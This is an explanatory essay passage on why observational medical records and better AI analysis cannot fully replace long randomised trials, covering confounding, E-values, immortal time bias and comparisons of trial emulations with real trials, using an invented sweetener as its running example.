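Better analysis can't make up for cases that haven't happened yet. In a randomised trial with equal groups, if the sweetener is harmless, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. If the hazard ratio is 1.2, about 54.5% of the cases will come from the sweetener group (1.2/2.2). It takes more than 900 cases to distinguish that split reliably from an even one, so 50 cases are too few.

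The number of cases limits how precisely these trials can estimate the hazard ratio (HR), and that limit can be calculated. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formula, in which each case adds p(1 − p) to the information about the hazard ratio. Here p is the sweetener group's share of the people still being followed. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the standard error of ln HR (its typical random error) is at least about 2/√N with N cases.

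With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.2. An estimated hazard ratio of 1.2 would then have a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.78, so the sweetener might protect the kidneys or raise the risk by more than three quarters. With 943 cases, the interval would narrow to 1.06–1.36.

This limit applies to an analysis that uses only who was in each group and who developed kidney disease. Researchers usually also know the participants' age, weight, kidney function and other traits at the start. By chance, one group may contain more people who were going to develop kidney disease anyway. **Prognostic adjustment** uses the starting information to correct for some of this imbalance, which reduces the noise in the comparison.

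The researchers first train a model on data from past patients who did not receive the treatment, to predict outcomes from people's characteristics. They then fix the model, use it to calculate a score for each participant from information collected before treatment, and include the scores in the analysis. The best-known version of this method is PROCOVA. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, explains that the method carries little risk because the treatment is assigned at random, so a poor model makes the adjustment less useful but does not make the comparison unfair.

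The saving depends on how well the scores predict the outcomes. Zhou and colleagues at the drug company Amgen extended the method to trials that count events. They showed that the proportion of events saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the score and a measure of the outcome that allows for how long each person was followed. If the scores explain 30% of the variation, a trial of the sweetener would need about 660 events instead of 943. In their simulations of a trial with 200 patients, power rose from about 43% to 65% when the past patients closely resembled those in the trial.

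Results from real trials are more modest. Yang, who works at the drug company AbbVie, cites a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial in which adjustment reduced the unexplained variation in patients' cognitive scores by about 9–15%. In a planning example for another Alzheimer's trial, from *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023), PROCOVA allowed the control group to be 20% smaller while keeping 80% power. The European Medicines Agency accepted PROCOVA in 2022 for Phase 2 and 3 trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a test score.

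A superintelligent system might build much better models. If it could predict perfectly who would develop kidney disease without the sweetener, any other case among users would have to be caused by it, and a handful of those cases would be enough to show that the sweetener causes kidney disease. It is hard to say how close anyone could get to perfect prediction, because kidney disease twenty years from now depends partly on infections, medicines and weight changes that have not happened yet. In any case, the first handful of cases caused by the sweetener would not appear until after year 10.

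The same kind of model can also forecast how patients in an unfinished trial will fare. Yang recommends this for planning, such as deciding whether to start preparing the next study, but warns that "forecasts are scenarios, not data". For a new compound, the model would have learned from people who took other things or nothing. If the sweetener causes a new kind of harm in year 11, the forecast will probably miss it.

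### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei says very effective treatments, such as the Covid vaccines, get through trials faster because their effects are large. Most drugs barely work, he argues, so researchers need huge studies to measure their small benefits. He thinks even the vaccines could have been ready in two months instead of nine.

Schoenfeld's formula supports this argument. A vaccine that prevents 90% of cases has a hazard ratio of 0.1, so by the formula a trial needs only about six events. The formula is unreliable with so few events, but the number needed is still far below 943. The pandemic also sped up the vaccine trials, because many participants could expect to be exposed to the virus within months.

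Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate things. AI may raise the chance of success, which is now only about 10% for a drug entering trials, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for outcomes. (Teslo attributes to Amodei the prediction that trials will take one year. In the transcript on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it is the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposes this. Amodei had just said that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast", although his 2024 essay does suggest about a year for a very effective drug.)

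Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. But better prediction hasn't been enough to make these trials quick. They still take years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

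Both arguments are sound, but Teslo's "better drug" is one that is more likely to work, while Amodei's is one that works better. An AI that was only more reliable at choosing drugs that work would leave the length of each trial unchanged, but one that designed much stronger drugs would shorten many trials. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs to record about 247 fractures, while a trial of a drug that prevents half of them needs only 65.

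These trials are long mainly because fractures are rare, so a company could also shorten them by recruiting more people, provided the drug starts to protect bones early. But the cost makes this unattractive, and Teslo is right that a superintelligent drug designer would not remove that obstacle by itself.

So Amodei's argument fits compounds that have a large effect on something that happens often and soon, such as a vaccine in an epidemic or a powerful drug for a cancer that kills within months. Teslo's argument fits drugs that have moderate effects on uncommon events, as many treatments for chronic disease do.

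Amodei's argument is also about benefits. A drug that works better does not have larger or earlier side effects. If a new osteoporosis drug proved effective in one year instead of four, patients would get it three years sooner, but doctors would start prescribing it with three years' less evidence about its late effects.

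## Why more data does not by itself remove confounding

More cases make a comparison more precise, but they don't remove other differences between the groups. Suppose that twenty years after the sweetener went on sale, researchers look up 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users in medical records and find kidney disease in 6% and 5% of them. The gap is 1 percentage point, give or take about 0.6. With a million people in each group, the margin would shrink to 0.06, but the researchers still couldn't tell from the gap whether the sweetener caused the extra disease.

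Statisticians call an effect identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data, together with stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. A 20-year randomised trial makes the sweetener's effect identifiable, although a small trial might estimate it badly. The effect may not be identifiable from ordinary medical records, and in that case increasing the number of records from a million to a billion would not help.

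### Two worlds with the same records

In world A, the sweetener causes kidney disease. Over 20 years, 6% of users and 5% of non-users develop it, and the two groups are otherwise alike.

In world B, the sweetener does nothing. Some people carry a hidden trait, perhaps an undiscovered gene variant, that gives them a 10% risk of kidney disease, while people without it never get the disease. The trait also gives people a sweet tooth, so 60% of users carry it, compared with 50% of non-users. The users' risk is 0.6 × 10% = 6%, and the non-users' risk is 0.5 × 10% = 5%.

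Records that show only who used the sweetener and who fell ill are identical in both worlds, so they don't change the odds between the two. A superintelligent system might have good reasons to think one world more likely than the other, but those reasons would have to come from outside these records.

A government deciding whether to ban the sweetener needs to know which world it is in. If half the population uses the sweetener, a ban would cut the overall risk from 5.5% to 5% in world A and leave it unchanged in world B. The same records also fit a world C, in which a ban would do harm. Suppose that 80% of users carry the trait and that the sweetener lowers a carrier's risk from 10% to 7.5%. The users' risk is again 6%, but a ban would raise the overall risk from 5.5% to 6.5%.

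A randomised trial or a test for the trait would distinguish between these worlds. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not work out, calls questions like this "data-limited" because unobserved causes are so entangled with the evidence that "many histories produce the same evidence".

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means asking how common kidney disease is among people who use the sweetener, written P(disease | use). Doing means asking how common it would be if someone made people use it, written P(disease | do(use)). Imagining means asking whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy without it. Records show P(disease | use) directly, but a regulator needs P(disease | do(use)).

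The survival rate among people who took a drug can be very different from the rate if everyone took it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant, and seldom to others. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

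Researchers could get the right answer from these records, provided that someone had written down each patient's blood pressure. They would compare treated and untreated patients separately at each level of blood pressure, and then average the results according to how common each level is:

P(survive | do(drug)) = sum over blood pressure levels of P(survive | drug, level) × P(level)

| Blood pressure | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
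|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

Epidemiologists call this adjustment. It works here because blood pressure was the only thing linking a doctor's decision to a patient's resistance, but nothing in the table shows that. If doctors had also favoured patients who looked robust, the same calculation would have given a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

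A causal graph records such knowledge. Each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect, and a missing arrow is a claim that there is none. In the drug example, arrows run from resistance to blood pressure, from blood pressure to the prescription, and from both resistance and the drug to survival. In this graph, adjusting for blood pressure blocks the only misleading path between the drug and survival.

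It also shows when adjusting is a mistake. If the sweetener harmed kidneys by raising blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure would hide some of the harm. This may have happened in the UK Biobank study of sweeteners and kidney disease. Many participants had presumably used sweeteners for years before the researchers recorded their weight and illnesses, so sweeteners might have caused some of the differences in weight and illness that the study adjusted for. The final ratio of 1.19 could therefore be too low, though it could also be too high for the reasons given earlier.

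Matching two groups on everything measured can make them less alike in what nobody measured, as it did in the simulations in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*. If two people match on every recorded reason for using a sweetener but only one of them uses it, an unrecorded reason probably explains the difference in use.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the difference between observing and intervening is a general problem. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for any set of mechanisms that could have produced some observations, another set would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. If the variables are related at all, the second set can be built like world B, with a single hidden cause driving all of them. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time or data solves this problem.

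A lack of correlation is no more reliable as evidence than a correlation. In another example from the same source, patients who take a drug recover exactly as often as patients who don't, but giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the only people it would help are those who don't take it.

Records are still useful under the theorem, but researchers have to combine them with some knowledge of how the world works, and the records alone cannot fully confirm that knowledge. Ibeling and Icard, who helped prove the theorem, concluded in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions are "statistically unverifiable in principle". They mention one set of assumptions under which passive observation is enough to work out every cause and effect: all the relationships are linear, the random variation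 does not follow a bell curve, and no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once. Few people would assume that relationships in the kidneys are linear, and whether there is a hidden factor is the question in dispute.

### What a better reasoner could add

Intelligence helps mostly by supplying better assumptions. The trait in world B has to both give people a taste for sweet drinks and damage their kidneys. A system that understood taste and kidneys in detail might know of an obvious candidate, or have strong reasons to doubt that one exists. It might also notice that some rule or accident had determined almost at random who consumed the sweetener.

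Language models already do a crude version of this. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which AI agents propose causal graphs from what they have read about the variables, argue over them, and fit them to data. One agent plays the video game Minecraft. It guesses from its records which items an action requires, then checks by taking an item away and trying again. That check is an experiment, which a collection of medical records lacks. Without such experiments, wrong background knowledge about the sweetener could go unnoticed for a long time.

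**Negative controls** can partly check for confounding. A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero, so any difference must come from confounding or some other error. For example, if the sweetener cannot cause disease during its silent period, the first ten years, users and non-users should fall ill equally often in that time. If 3% of users and 2.5% of non-users fall ill instead, the ratio is already 1.2 before the sweetener could have had any effect. Finding the same ratio in the next ten years would then be little reason to blame the sweetener.

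This check would also detect bias from people who took up the sweetener because they were already unwell, a concern George Washington University (2019) raises about diet soda in its teaching slides on sensitivity analysis. But the method assumes that the researchers are right about the latency, and that whatever distorts the early comparison distorts the later one in the same way. Finding a difference is good evidence of confounding, but finding none is only mildly reassuring, because the check would miss a hidden trait that itself took ten years to cause disease.

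Another approach is to look for **proxies**, measurable traces of the hidden trait. Suppose the records in world B include a blood test that correctly classifies 80% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers. Ordinary adjustment for the test result shrinks the false effect only from 1 percentage point to about 0.65, because the test misclassifies 20% of each group.

A system that knew the test's error rate could correct for it. The test is positive in 56% of users, so 60% of users must be carriers (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). Similar algebra shows that the risk is 10% for carriers and zero for others, whether or not they use the sweetener, so the sweetener's estimated effect is zero. With a second test whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the system could estimate the error rates from the records.

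A superintelligence might gain most here, since it could search millions of prescriptions, scans and shopping receipts for signs of hidden traits. But the algebra assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to who uses the sweetener or who falls ill, and that the trait is the only hidden confounder. With several proxies, the system could check whether they all lead to the same answer, but it could not detect a second trait that was not reflected in any of them.

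If no assumption seems safe, researchers can settle for **bounds**, a range that must contain the effect. Suppose again that half the population uses the sweetener, and that 6% of users and 5% of non-users fell ill. Nobody knows how many of the non-users would have fallen ill if they had used it; it could be none or all of them, or any number in between. If everyone had used it, the overall risk would therefore have been between 3% and 53%. By the same reasoning, if nobody had used it, the risk would have been between 2.5% and 52.5%. The effect therefore lies between −49.5 and +50.5 percentage points.

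That range is safe but too wide to be useful in practice. Assumptions will narrow it, but more records of the same kind will not. If we assume that neither group's risk could exceed 10%, with or without the sweetener, the range shrinks to between −4.5 and +5.5 points. If we also assume that the sweetener cannot protect anyone, it shrinks to between 0 and 5.5 points. Toxicology might justify both assumptions, but the records cannot confirm either, and the range would still include no effect.

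### Smoking and the size of a hidden cause

A range that wide allows for every imaginable confounder. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers can instead ask how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away their finding, and then judge whether one that strong is likely to exist. The method grew out of the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Thun (2005) reports in *When truth is unwelcome* that five studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer came out within nine months in 1950. Burney (1959), then US Surgeon General, cited lung cancer death rates among people whose smoking had not been randomly assigned: 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

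Ronald Fisher, the statistician who did most to establish randomised experiments, was not convinced that smoking caused cancer. He suggested that some people's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he complained that further research had consisted largely of "repetition of observations of the same kind". He was right that repetition could not settle the matter, because if genes had produced the link in one study, they would also produce it in other studies of the same kind.

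In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* with an argument about the size of the effect. Smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a hidden factor X causes all lung cancer. Each group's risk is then proportional to the share of its members who have X, so X must be about nine times as common among smokers. If people without X can also get lung cancer, X must be even more common among smokers than that, because the additional cases bring the two groups' cancer rates closer together.

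*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a confounder X alone to explain this, X would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers. If even 2% of non-smokers had carried X, 120% of heavy smokers would have had to carry it, which is impossible. Nobody could name a plausible candidate for X.

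Cornfield and his colleagues also argued against Joseph Berkson, a sceptical medical statistician who had suggested that the non-smokers in these studies were unusually healthy when they joined. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but it grew. Zwahlen notes that no single study settled the question. Each finding was more likely if smoking caused cancer than if it did not, and together the evidence became overwhelming.

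The same reasoning does not rule out confounding for the sweetener. A trait that explains away a ratio of 1.2 needs to be only 1.2 times as common among users as among non-users, as it is in world B (60% against 50%).

World B's trait is extreme in another way, because nobody without it ever gets the disease. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out what weaker traits can do. If a trait is a times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of disease by b, the largest risk ratio it can create by itself is:

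a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives what VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio. A confounder can explain it away entirely only if its association with the exposure or with the disease is at least as strong as the E-value.

| Association | Risk ratio | E-value |
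|---|---|---|
| DES before birth and clear cell cancer | about 40 | about 80 |
| Smoking and lung cancer | 9 | 17.5 |
| The invented sweetener and kidney disease | 1.2 | 1.69 |
| Real sweeteners and kidney disease, adjusted for the most factors | 1.19 | 1.67 |

Hardly any causes of smoking are 17 times more common in smokers than in nonsmokers, and even fewer also multiply the risk of cancer by 17. But many things are associated with both diet and health by a factor of 1.7. This is why doctors could accept that DES and cigarettes cause cancer without a trial long enough to show it, while researchers still argue about sweeteners.

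An E-value is the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain an association, so a low one does not show that confounding is responsible. A confounder that weak would be enough only if every exposed person had it. An unmeasured trait as common in each group as diabetes was in the UK Biobank study would have to multiply the risk of kidney disease by about four to produce a ratio of 1.19. Several weaker traits together could also produce this ratio.

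The E-value also covers only confounding, not errors in recording who used what. Data cannot show whether a confounder strong enough to explain the result exists, so researchers have to judge how likely that is, and they often don't. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) describes a sample of 69 papers, 52 of which apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

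### Thousands of measurements and 663 experiments

A system that measured thousands of things about each person might leave few confounders unmeasured. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this idea on Facebook advertisements whose effects had already been measured in randomised experiments.

Researchers used 663 Facebook advertising experiments, with a median of 7.3 million people in each. Facebook had chosen at random who could be shown an ad, so comparing those people with the rest gave the ad's true effect. The researchers then set the control groups aside, as if nobody had run an experiment, and compared people who saw the ad with people who could have been shown it but never saw it. In a typical case, 23% of those who could have been shown the ad never saw it.

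Confounding was severe because people who spend more time on Facebook see more ads and also tend to do more online, and because Facebook's software targets people who are likely to respond. To correct for this, the researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own prediction of how that user would respond.

The researchers tried two methods. Matching sorts people into 100 groups with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad, then compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each group. Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts who will buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. Both methods used neural networks for their predictions. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase in actions that the ad caused among people who saw it.

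| Action | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For about three quarters of the 1,673 outcomes, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. It improved on the raw comparison about four times in five, but not by nearly enough to match the experiment. The samples were enormous, so the errors didn't come from having too few people.

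Gordon and colleagues think it was more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An automatic auction decides which ad each person sees, and Facebook does not keep all the details that go into it. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built an ad-buying system that kept a detailed record of the bids. Like the blood pressure readings in the drug example, that record captured how people came to be exposed, and with it he could reproduce the result of a randomised experiment.

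Advertising is probably a harder test than most health questions, because the software targets people who are likely to buy. The neural networks were also far less capable than a superintelligence would be, and a better system might have inferred some of the missing details from the 5,000 facts. But only a comparison with the experiments could have shown how much it was still missing. The sweetener has no equivalent of the auction record, because nobody writes down why people choose it.

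## How closely analyses of medical records match trials

In the Facebook experiments, the corrected estimates were still not close to the true effects, even with thousands of measurements per person. Medical researchers have run the same kind of check on drugs with a more careful method, and their estimates were much closer.

The method is target trial emulation. Researchers write the full protocol of the randomised trial they would like to have, then copy it step by step in records that already exist. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out the general approach in 2016. For the invented sweetener, the protocol might look like this:

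| Step | Choice for the sweetener |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | adults with healthy kidneys who have not used the sweetener in the past year |
| Treatment strategies | start using it every day, or do not start |
| Assignment | pair each starter with a non-starter who seemed equally likely to start |
| Time zero | the day an eligible person starts, and the same day for the paired non-starter |
| Follow-up | from time zero until kidney disease, death or 20 years |
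| Outcome | chronic kidney disease, shown by repeated blood tests |
| Analysis | compare the 20-year risks, keeping everyone in the group they began in |

With good records, researchers can copy most of these steps closely. The exception is random assignment, because pairing similar people balances the groups only on what the records include.

### An error that the method prevents

Mistakes about time zero can reverse a result. Suppose researchers skip the protocol and compare "long-term users", who used the sweetener for at least five years, with people who never used it, counting kidney disease from the first purchase. Suppose also that anyone who falls ill stops using the sweetener. Then nobody who falls ill in the first five years can become a long-term user, so that group has no cases in those years, while the non-users still do.

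Cases not caused by the sweetener occur at a rate of 0.25% a year, but the long-term users have 15 years of them instead of 20. Even with the sweetener's extra cases, only about 4.8% of long-term users develop the disease, compared with 5% of non-users, so the harmful sweetener looks slightly protective.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A target trial prevents it because a trial must assign people to groups at the start, when nobody knows who will still be using the sweetener in five years.

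*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found this error in 57% of observational studies. It also describes a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation found almost no difference in deaths (hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97), in line with the trial. Conventional analyses with timing errors found an association in the opposite direction.

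### Hormone therapy after the menopause

Better design also helped explain one of the best-known disagreements between records and a trial. Observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones after the menopause had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* reports more heart disease in the hormone group over 5.6 years.

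Confounding was an obvious possible explanation. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that women's ideas about youth and femininity affect whether they take hormones, and that these ideas may be associated with unmeasured differences in health. In one study it mentions, adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of trials.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, looked for design errors instead, going back to the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses and one of the studies that had suggested a benefit. Earlier analyses had compared women's time on hormones with their time off them. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* notes that this comparison does not properly correspond to any trial. It can miss harm that comes soon after starting, because women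 who have taken hormones for years are the ones who got through the early period safely.

Hernán and his colleagues analyzed the survey as if it were a series of trials. At the start of each trial, they divided the eligible women into those who were starting hormones and those who were not. They then followed both groups, regardless of whether the women later started or stopped taking hormones.

| Comparison of starters with non-starters | Hazard ratio for heart disease | 95% interval |
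|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61–1.14 |
| Women further from menopause | 1.12 | 0.84–1.48 |

The large benefit had disappeared, and the estimates were similar to the trial's. Hernán and colleagues concluded that the disagreement could largely be due to how long researchers had followed the women and how long after menopause the women had started treatment.

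This case is encouraging for a superintelligent system because the reanalysis needed no new participants. A better analyst could have cast serious doubt on the 40–50% benefit years earlier. Establishing the harm would have been much harder, because the interval for the first two years runs from a slight benefit to more than double the risk.

Hernán and his colleagues also already knew the trial's result. Someone without that knowledge would have had several reasonable analyses with different answers, and no trial to check them against. A superintelligence would presumably make few design errors and could argue well for its choice of analysis. But if healthier women had chosen hormones for reasons that nobody recorded, even the best-designed analysis of the survey might not have identified the effect.

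### Thirty-two trials copied in insurance claims

One success could be luck, so the RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the method against 32 drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss published the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. They used three American databases of insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and medicines dispensed by pharmacies.

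The researchers deliberately picked trials that looked possible to copy. The claims data had to include the treatment, the outcome and the main entry criteria, matching had to balance the main confounders, and there had to be enough patients to give at least as much statistical power as the trial. The researchers registered each protocol before looking at the results, then matched patients on more than 100 characteristics from the six months before treatment (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*).

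The correlation between the results of the trials and their emulations was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. These figures are tentative because the researchers decided what counted as a close copy after the main analysis, and because leaving out one or two unusual trials could move the overall correlation anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

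Some individual results, all hazard ratios, are more informative:

| Trial | What it tested | Trial result | Claims before matching | Claims after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | diabetes drug, heart disease | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| TECOS | diabetes drug, heart disease | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | diabetes drug, heart disease | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | inhaler for chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
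| DAPA-CKD | drug for chronic kidney disease | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

In the emulation of the LEADER trial, matching removed most of the confounding. The emulation of the IMPACT trial found an effect in the opposite direction from the trial's, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Unlike patients in ordinary care, those in the trial had to stop their usual medication when they joined, which can make patients worse for a short time.

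The results for TECOS and SAVOR-TIMI are the most worrying for anyone studying the sweetener. Both drugs made practically no difference to heart disease in the trials, but the emulations found reductions of 11% and 19%. The trials compared the drugs with a placebo, but insurers don't pay for placebos, so the researchers compared them with much cheaper, older drugs instead. They expected some confounding to remain, because richer and poorer patients may get different drugs and insurance claims contain little about income.

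The emulation of TECOS was also precise, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.91, so more patients would not have corrected its error. An error of the same proportion would make the sweetener's true ratio of 1.2 look like about 1.09.

Across all the pairs, the trial and its emulation usually agreed to within a factor of about 1.5. If a trial's result was 1.2, for example, the emulation's result would usually be between about 0.8 and 1.8. Some of that spread is due to chance, since the trials were not perfectly precise either.

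### What 79% agreement means

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues is broader, covering 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies. The correlation between trial and emulation results was only 0.58, although it rose to 0.83 among the 62 emulations that copied their trials most closely. The review also gives two measures of agreement, 79% and 69%, which are easy to misread.

The 79% is **standardised difference agreement**. It uses this formula, in which SE is the standard error of each result's ln HR:

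z = (ln HR of trial − ln HR of emulation) / √(SE of trial² + SE of emulation²)

A pair agrees if z is between −1.96 and 1.96, meaning chance could easily explain the difference. If every emulation had been estimating exactly the same effect as its trial, about 95% of pairs would have agreed.

The 69% is **estimate agreement**, the share of emulations whose result fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Even perfect emulations would often fail this test, because they have random error too. About 83% of them would pass if each were as precise as its trial.

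So emulations do only somewhat worse than perfect copies would. But both measures are lenient when the effect is small. Suppose a trial of the sweetener gave a hazard ratio of 1.2 and an emulation gave 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale. Then z is 0.182/0.141, or about 1.3, so the two results count as agreeing. The trial's interval runs from 0.99 to 1.46, which includes 1.0, so the pair passes the other test as well. The emulation would count as a success on both measures even though it missed the harm completely.

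Observational studies that weren't designed to emulate trials do just as well on a similar test. Hong, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, compared such studies with trials and found no significant difference in 79.7% of 74 pairs. But the results differed by a factor of more than about 1.4 in 43.2% of pairs, compared with only 17% in the 2026 review. The two reviews cover different drugs and diseases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful design prevents many large errors that the agreement measures miss.

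Another reason for caution is that almost all the researchers whose studies were in the 2026 review knew the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. Someone who knows the right answer may, without meaning to cheat, keep adjusting an analysis until it produces that answer. In an earlier comparison cited in the review, 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated how much the treatments reduced deaths. Those studies were not target trial emulations, so poor design may also have contributed to the error.

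### Predictions made before the trial reported

The best way to deal with this problem is to emulate a trial that has not finished. According to *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Non-randomized Real-world Evidence Studies* (Wang, 2023), RCT-DUPLICATE planned to predict the results of seven ongoing trials, and its 2023 results include two of them. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial later gave 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared the heart risks of two prostate cancer drugs, the emulation gave 1.35 and the trial 1.28. Both predictions were good, but the PRONOUNCE trial's result was so imprecise (0.59 to 2.79) that a wide range of predictions would have been consistent with it.

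A newer study, *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2025), examined two widely used drugs for diabetes and obesity. It emulated SURPASS-CVOT, a trial that compared tirzepatide with an older drug, dulaglutide. The researchers fixed their protocol before the trial's results were available, though the results came out while they were still working. The emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.83 for heart attack, stroke or death, and the trial gave 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.01. The results agree, but only narrowly, because the emulation's estimate is at the lower limit of the trial's interval.

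They also emulated SUSTAIN-6, a finished trial of semaglutide against a placebo. They used sitagliptin as a stand-in for the placebo, which TECOS had found to have no effect on heart disease. Sitagliptin costs about as much as semaglutide, which should reduce the problem with income. The emulation's ratio for the main outcome was 0.68, close to the trial's 0.74. But the emulation also suggested that semaglutide cut deaths by 42% (a ratio of 0.58), while the trial had found no reduction (1.05).

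Krüger and colleagues think doctors may have avoided starting semaglutide in patients they expected to die soon. When the researchers compared the same two drugs in a wider group of patients, they included two negative controls, a hernia and a back problem, which neither drug should affect. The controls showed nothing wrong, but they could not detect this bias because a patient with a few months to live is not especially likely to get a hernia. The researchers found the bias only because they had a trial to compare with, and they left deaths out of their later analysis of semaglutide.

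After checking their method this way, they compared semaglutide directly with tirzepatide to answer a question that no trial had answered. They found little difference (1.06, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.18). Shirley Wang, who co-directs RCT-DUPLICATE, sees this as the purpose of such work. "We love RCTs, but they can't answer all questions," she told the Harvard Gazette (*Real world answers for patients running out of time*, 2026).

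### Why slow effects are harder

These tests probably make the method look better than it would be for the sweetener, because most of them concern effects that appear quickly. In the wider comparison of semaglutide with sitagliptin, the researchers followed patients on treatment for an average of just over six months, and follow-up most often ended because the patient stopped taking the drug.

Only three of the 32 trials in RCT-DUPLICATE showed delayed or changing effects. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) found that three features of the trials accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance between the trials and their emulations: treatment that began in hospital, patients having to stop existing medicines, and delayed drug effects. Patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug before a delayed effect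 can appear, whereas trial staff work hard to keep patients on it.

If Heyard and her colleagues are right, emulations disagree with trials mainly because they study slightly different questions, and hidden confounding is less of a problem than sceptics fear. But the team had only 29 pairs of trials and emulations and chose among 1,024 possible models, so the chosen model may fit partly by chance. Of the three trials with delayed effects, one had no usable combined result. In the other two, the emulation found a smaller benefit than the trial. The 2026 review also found worse agreement for delayed effects, based on eight such pairs.

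Most of the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE also compared one drug with another. This makes confounding much easier to control, because people starting two diabetes drugs have a lot in common. Researchers could compare people who start the new sweetener with people who start an old one, but they would see no difference if both sweeteners damaged the kidneys equally.

The 2026 review excluded lifestyle interventions, partly because they are hard to measure in ordinary records. Pharmacies record every packet of semaglutide they dispense, but there is no similar record of how much sweetener people consume. There is also no 20-year randomised trial of a sweetener that could reveal an error like the one about semaglutide and deaths.

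### What AI agents can do now

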